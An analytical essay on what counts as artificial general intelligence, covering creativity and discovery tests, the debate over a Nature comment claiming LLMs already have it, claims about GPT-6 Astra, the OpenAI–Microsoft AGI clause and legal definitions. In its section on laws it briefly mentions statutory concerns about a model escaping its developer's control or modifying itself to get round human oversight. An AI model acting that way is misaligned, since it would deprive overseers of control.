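Boden reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter didn't believe traditional AI methods could produce music of human quality until he played some mazurkas that the program Emmy had composed in the style of Chopin. But Emmy was imitating a style Chopin had developed, so even a perfect mazurka would be an example of exploring a style rather than transforming it.

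### Average originality and variety

A model's answers can be more original than people's on average but less varied. Suppose 100 writers each ask the same chatbot for a plot. Judges give every plot four out of five for originality, but 40 of the plots are about a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from the future. Another 100 writers think of their own plots, which average three out of five but are all different.

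Most scoring methods miss repetition across answers because they grade each answer separately. The Divergent Association Task rewards variety among the ten words in one list, but a model could give the same list 700 times and get the same high score each time. One of the studies in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* found that GPT-4 did better than about 85 percent of people on this task but was unreliable and repetitive.

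Variety in the answers is also different from variety in the scores. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, people's scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850 and models' scores from 0.689 to 0.825. The models scored more consistently, but these ranges don't show whether they kept using the same words. Someone who needs one decent idea would do better to ask a model than a random person, but a publisher who can read 1,000 submissions and keep the best might prefer submissions from people.

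A fair test of variety also needs the right comparison. A person who had to invent 100 plots would start repeating themselves too, but they could remember their earlier plots and avoid them, which a chatbot often can't do in a new session. Testers could ask a model for 100 plots in a single session, then for one plot in each of 100 separate sessions, and compare both sets with plots from one person and from 100 people. If the model was repetitive only across separate sessions, the cause would be mainly a lack of memory. This repetition might not matter much for definitions that compare AGI with a single person, but it would matter a great deal if millions of people relied on the same system for ideas.

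### Discovery

In Hassabis's Einstein Test, researchers would train a system only on what people knew before a major theory, then see whether it could reach the theory by itself. For general relativity, they would have to leave out everything written about the theory after Einstein completed it in 1915. Mappouras suggests a similar test for music. A system would learn only music from before a certain date, such as the early 1800s, and would pass if it produced a genre that people invented later.

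This kind of test avoids two of the usual problems. If the training data ends early enough, the system can't have memorised the answer. And judges already know the theory is valuable, so they are less likely to dismiss it the way people dismissed Semmelweis. The discovery would be new only to the system, but it would be good evidence that the system could make discoveries that are new to everyone.

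Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, for example. There is also far less old text than a modern language model normally learns from. The examiner can also give away too much. In the 1970s and 1980s the BACON programs rediscovered several scientific laws, including Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, from the data that the original scientists had used. Boden objects that their programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, whereas the great achievement of scientists such as Galileo was to ask whether mathematics could describe nature at all. Similarly, an examiner who asked for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime would have supplied Einstein's main idea.

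Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the test would identify only exceptional creativity. Almost every physicist alive in 1915 failed to discover general relativity, so a system could be as creative as most of them and still fail.

Unsolved problems can also be used to test discovery, because no training data can contain the answer unless somebody has published it without others noticing. Benchmarks are less useful for this purpose because the people who set the problems already have the answers. AGI Society notes that OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Solving them shows great skill but doesn't add to what mathematicians know.

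In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to an unsolved mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether smooth solutions always exist in three dimensions or can break down. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra then translated it into a formal language and verified it. On 10 September AGI Society said that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny and that a result from the internal model does not necessarily show what Astra can do.

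Formal verification is stronger evidence that a proof is correct than an assessment by the model that wrote it. In a fully formal proof, software checks that each step follows from earlier steps, so it matters little who wrote the proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a proof of a slightly different statement would not solve it.

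If the proof is correct, it is historically new and clearly valuable, and generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. That would be strong evidence of exceptional creativity in mathematics, although the credit the model deserves depends on how much people guided it. The methods in the proof would determine whether the model explored existing mathematics or transformed it. People chose the problem, so a correct proof would not show that the model could come up with an important conjecture of its own, which Hassabis requires of AGI.

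## Who declares AGI: claims, contracts and laws

Nobody has the job of deciding whether AGI exists. Researchers can argue that it does, executives can announce it, and people who draft contracts and laws can define it however they like. The answer can be worth a lot of money. Until April 2026, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's future revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's technology.

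### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that today's large language models do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
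2. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or can do every task.
3. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
5. Current language models do as well in many fields as people whom we credit with general intelligence, and often better.
6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

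The first two steps set different standards. The first, "almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do", could include tasks that only a few specialists can do, whereas the second requires only what one person can do. The comment's lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, chooses the easier standard in Johnson's account for UC San Diego: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

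Chen and his co-authors consider three tiers of evidence rather than propose a single test, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

| Tier | Evidence required | Their verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
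| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed, and few people meet it either |

The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes several of their answers to objections in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They consider insisting on a body a bias towards humans. People would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and could talk to us only by radio. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

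They accept that language models don't set their own goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user asks. But they don't think intelligence requires autonomy. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that does nothing but answer questions accurately.

Another objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good at chess as one who took one. Chollet would agree that the two are equally good at chess, but by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

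### Replies to the *Nature* comment

The comment's answer on embodiment is probably its weakest part. Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it biased to count controlling a body, even though humans can do that. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving one's muscles isn't a cognitive task, but they would then need to explain which tasks are cognitive, and the examples of the alien and Hawking don't help with that.

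Will Conner, another reader, objected that a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. He also thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. The Oracle is a counterexample only for people who already accept that a system without its own goals can be generally intelligent. OpenAI's charter partly supports Conner's view, since it requires AGI to be autonomous.

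The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the fourth step, that fairness requires the same standard for people and machines. He argued that the origin of a behaviour is part of the evidence about what it means. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, engineers trained language models on a vast amount of human writing, so a human-sounding answer is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

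Maudlin's objection is good, but it weakens some evidence more than other evidence. A model could have learned to make small talk by imitation, but a correct solution to a new mathematical problem is much harder to explain that way. Maudlin goes further and, like Block, holds that no output could be enough evidence, because in principle a giant table of stored answers could produce it.

Vannacci (2026), in a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, also treats people and machines differently. He argues that statistical text prediction is a sufficient explanation of what language models do, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. He would accept a claim of AGI only with evidence that the system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

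This requirement seems too strong. A calculator still adds even when we can describe its circuits completely, and people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained how brain cells produce every human thought. Like the Lovelace Test, Vannacci's standard makes a machine's status depend partly on how well its engineers understand it.

The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models' final ratings often matched people's. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently, even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain.

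Quattrociocchi and colleagues use this experiment to argue that similar behaviour can hide very different processes. The final ratings did hide the difference, but the researchers found it by looking at another aspect of behaviour, how confident the answers were. The experiment is therefore a better argument for making behavioural tests harder than for abandoning them. An examiner could include questions that nobody can answer from the evidence provided, and mark confident answers as wrong.

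They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible ability that carries over to new situations, and that some people later redefined it in terms of benchmarks or economic value. But economic definitions are not a recent corruption of the term, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was already largely about replacing people at work. Their description of the original meaning fits Goertzel's group better.

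Their economic evidence is weak too. They cite 2023 studies of which work tasks AI could do, and an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The task studies predate the systems Chen and colleagues were discussing. The productivity estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do, and firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

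Other critics reject Chen and colleagues' framing of the question. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their argument to functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* objects that they must establish what intelligence is before looking for it in a machine. All three tiers consist of performance, so readers who reject functionalism have little reason to find them persuasive.

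*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase has acquired meanings that the first doesn't have. Someone could agree with Agüera y Arcas that a chatbot has some general intelligence and still deny that it is the AGI that OpenAI's charter describes or Metaculus users are forecasting.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

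OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips that many AI developers use, posted that "AGI has arrived."

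Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, a market research firm, agrees in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but accepts his conclusion in the title.

AGI Society tried to supply the missing evidence by comparing Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed for general intelligence. The table sorts the main tests by whether anyone has run them.

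| Test | Published result for Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Near-perfect only with OpenAI's memory features |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6%, according to OpenAI | High score, but no pass mark for AGI |
| OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench | 72.6%, 59.3%, 57.9% and 41.4%, according to OpenAI | Partial success, but no pass mark for AGI |
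| Turing's imitation game | None, only evidence from earlier GPT models | Not run on Astra |
| Lovelace Test | None, only evidence from earlier GPT models | Not run on Astra |
| Coffee test, robot student test, Nilsson's employment test | None known | Apparently never run on Astra |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No known success | No formal attempt known |

Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 is the closest to a clear failure, because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Most of the other benchmarks can't show whether Astra is an AGI, since nobody has said what score an AGI would need.

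Evidence from older GPT models is a reasonable guide to how Astra would do in Turing's game. Astra could probably do at least as well as GPT-4.5 in a short chat, though someone should check. The same evidence is a much weaker guide to the Lovelace Test, which depends on what the designers of the particular system can explain.

Nobody has given Astra any of the tests that need a body, or the tests that take longest. A benchmark takes days and produces a score that the developer can use in a press release. Putting a model through a university degree or a long list of vocational exams takes much more time and money, and a developer has little reason to pay for a test that its model might fail. Any count of passed tests will therefore tend to favour the claim that AGI has arrived, unless it also lists the tests nobody has tried.

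Toby Walsh, who proposed the meta-Turing test, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI. He expects there will probably never be a single test, because AGI is meant to be general. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He was describing the help it gives him with his own work, which covers a much smaller range of tasks than everything he can do. If Astra could do all of those things, that would be a strong argument for AGI by the standard of a single person.

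Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take the opposite position to Huang's in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that no machine will ever be an AGI. They regard human beings, and the processes in which people show intelligence, as complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They emphasise "non-ergodic" environments, which roughly means environments whose future behaviour can't be reliably predicted even from a very long record of their past.

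Landgrebe and Smith reject two theoretical replies. One relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of mathematical functions. The other relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, presumably including a brain. Even if they are right about both, a simpler reply is that people can't accurately predict open-ended environments either, yet they manage to run hospitals and raise children in them. Anyone arguing that AGI is impossible has to explain why a machine would need a better model of the world than a person has.

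They also argue that benchmark scores are unreliable because questions leak, tests are badly made and developers optimise for the score. These complaints are easier to check, and they explain some results better than others. ARC-AGI-3, for example, keeps its test games secret, which makes leaks less likely, though its scores are little evidence of ability at practical work.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

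At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks, which are roughly as follows:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and the jokes, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
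4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
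9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, with little or no human help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage regarded success on at least eight of their tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. When Astra came out, Marcus hoped that someone would try it on these tasks. Physics Forums' *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them.

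Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. It also complains that Marcus helped to develop the ten-domain definition behind the AGI Score, then turned to this harder list when Huang made his claim. The requirement to do eight of the ten tasks strengthens the first objection. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a major prize, so a system that did the other seven perfectly would still have to write a prizewinning book or screenplay, or make a Nobel-level discovery. Very few people could do any of those three, and probably no one has ever been able to do eight of the ten.

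In Marcus's defence, he and Brundage chose the tasks for a bet, so they needed some that AI might not be able to do by 2027. If a single system did eight of the tasks, few people would deny that it was generally intelligent, but a system that did only six might also be an AGI.

The list also shows how the idea of AGI has moved away from the physical world, as Mitchell described. Four of the five tasks Marcus proposed in 2022 reappear in some form, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen does not. A system still needs to follow pictures and sound to understand a film, but it no longer needs to handle physical objects.

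Some current systems have probably come closer than Marcus's remark suggests. OpenAI says that Astra translated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof into formal language, a difficult example of the tenth task. But that is only one proof, and the task covers proofs in general. To test a model on all ten tasks, someone would also have to choose the proofs, games and novels and judge the results. Until then, we can't infer much from the lack of a known success about how many of the ten a new model could do.

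### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, in return for rights to use and sell its technology. Those rights excluded anything that counted as AGI. When the partnership began, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI's technology had become AGI.

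The original contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), apparently a copy of a news item from The Verge, reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The wording poses the same difficulties in both documents, but a court might have had to resolve them for the contract.

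A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly tied AGI to profits. Willison quotes a press summary of documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to the documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

The $100 billion profit condition is inadequate as a definition of intelligence. If OpenAI built a system that could do every office job, but three competitors sold equally good ones, prices might fall so far that nobody earned $100 billion. A system that could only place advertisements might earn that much if it had no rivals. The condition also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast the system's profits.

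The definition makes more sense as a rule about money. OpenAI had capped how much its early investors could earn, and under the profit test Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay those investors in full. This protected Microsoft's investment from a surprising benchmark result.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration it made. The announcement did not name the experts, define AGI or describe the evidence they would consider.

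In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed. They then replaced much of the arrangement with terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April. The table compares the two sets of terms.

| Subject | October 2025, before AGI | October 2025, after AGI | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Microsoft has exclusive rights, and its Azure cloud service is the only one to offer developers direct access to the models | Ends | Microsoft's licence is not exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud service |
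| Models and products | Microsoft can use them through 2032 | Still through 2032, including later models, with safety measures | Through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft can use them through 2030 | Rights end when the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue | The agreement ends when the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

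The panel of October 2025 could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built an AGI and did not declare it, the published terms gave the panel no way to act. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare, since verification would end the revenue share. It might also have had reasons to wait, such as avoiding a quarrel with its largest partner or the attention of regulators.

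Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI makes the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. They are almost certainly right about the payments and the exclusive licence. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's access to research methods still depends on either.

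So Brockman could say in September 2026 that AGI was here without raising doubts about OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have ended a major commercial arrangement. The change may have made executives freer to use the word, but the published terms can't show whether it did.

The leaders of both companies had already played down the term. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the companies signed an agreement that relied on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" then. This goal is narrower than AGI, but defining it after the event would have the same weakness as letting a single company control the definition.

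### What laws define

Few laws refer to AGI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of what products developers later build with them. The definition doesn't compare models with humans, so a model can be general-purpose even if it does all its tasks worse than a schoolchild.

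The Act's introductory text suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, should count as significantly general. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the indication is instead more than 10^23 computing operations in training and the ability to produce language, or to produce images or video from text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times that much computing, and very few people would call it an AGI.

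Modality matters under the guidelines, but a model can qualify with only one kind of output, such as text or speech. The guidelines exclude narrow systems, even those that used a lot of computing, such as a model trained only to transcribe speech.

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model falls into this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, so it doesn't have to wait for the developer, which avoids the gap in the OpenAI–Microsoft procedure.

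California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also sets its threshold by computing power, covering "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It does not define AGI but describes particular dangers, such as a model that gives expert-level help with making biological weapons, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

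The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended environments, and that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains. The system would also need the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

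The bill's second condition is close to common definitions of AGI, since a system can meet it by matching people in most domains. A system could therefore be "superintelligent" without outperforming anyone. Like OpenAI's charter, the bill doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or how to count domains. A regulator would have to settle both before applying it.

None of these definitions uses a Turing test or requires a system to work in several modalities. The AI Act's rules on deception come closest to Turing's criterion. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act also defines a "deep fake" partly by whether an image, sound recording or video would falsely appear authentic to a person. Both provisions concern whether people can be fooled, but neither treats fooling them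 as a sign of intelligence.

### One fixed definition or separate thresholds

A single legal definition of AGI would have some advantages. Companies and the public would know in advance when new duties began, and an executive could not change the standard in an interview. The definition might also cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. A system that was fairly good at persuasion, programming, planning and chemistry might be more dangerous than people would expect from its separate scores, because it could combine these abilities in one long project.

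Writing the definition is difficult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning unless it specifies which tasks count, how much weight each one has, how performance is judged and what resources the system may use. In the worked example, a system passed or failed as wages changed. A legislature could set all these terms by law, but people with money at stake would then argue about the weights.

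*The Relativity of AGI* also uses results from mathematical logic to argue that a system can't certify itself as an AGI. That argument doesn't cover companies, but the case for having outsiders judge their claims is simpler, because a developer usually has money at stake in the answer.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that focusing on such a contested idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Their argument is about research, but the same problem affects regulation. If a law depends on whether a system is an AGI, experts will spend their time on that question instead of on whether the system can break into a power station's computers.

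With separate thresholds, a law can apply to each ability when it appears. A model could become very good at finding weaknesses in software years before it could learn an ordinary job, so a rule that applied only to AGI would take effect too late. Another model might match most people at most tasks yet need few restrictions. Each threshold can also have its own test and consequence, such as tighter security for one ability and a warning label for another.

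A drawback of such thresholds is that regulators have to keep adding to the list, and they can only add dangers they have thought of. Computing power avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular danger, and it is also easy to measure. But it is an indirect measure, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models need testing, then test for specific dangerous abilities and for long tasks that combine several of them.

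The choice of modalities would depend on the danger. A test for telephone fraud should use live speech and people who are trying to identify the machine, while a test of hacking needs little more than a computer. A physical Turing test would matter mainly for robots that might pass for people. For a law about workplace accidents, it would be more useful to measure how often a robot hurts someone.

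A fixed definition of AGI can work in a private contract if both sides accept it and name somebody to apply it. But OpenAI and Microsoft came to prefer calendar dates and a cap on payments, which accountants can check without defining intelligence.
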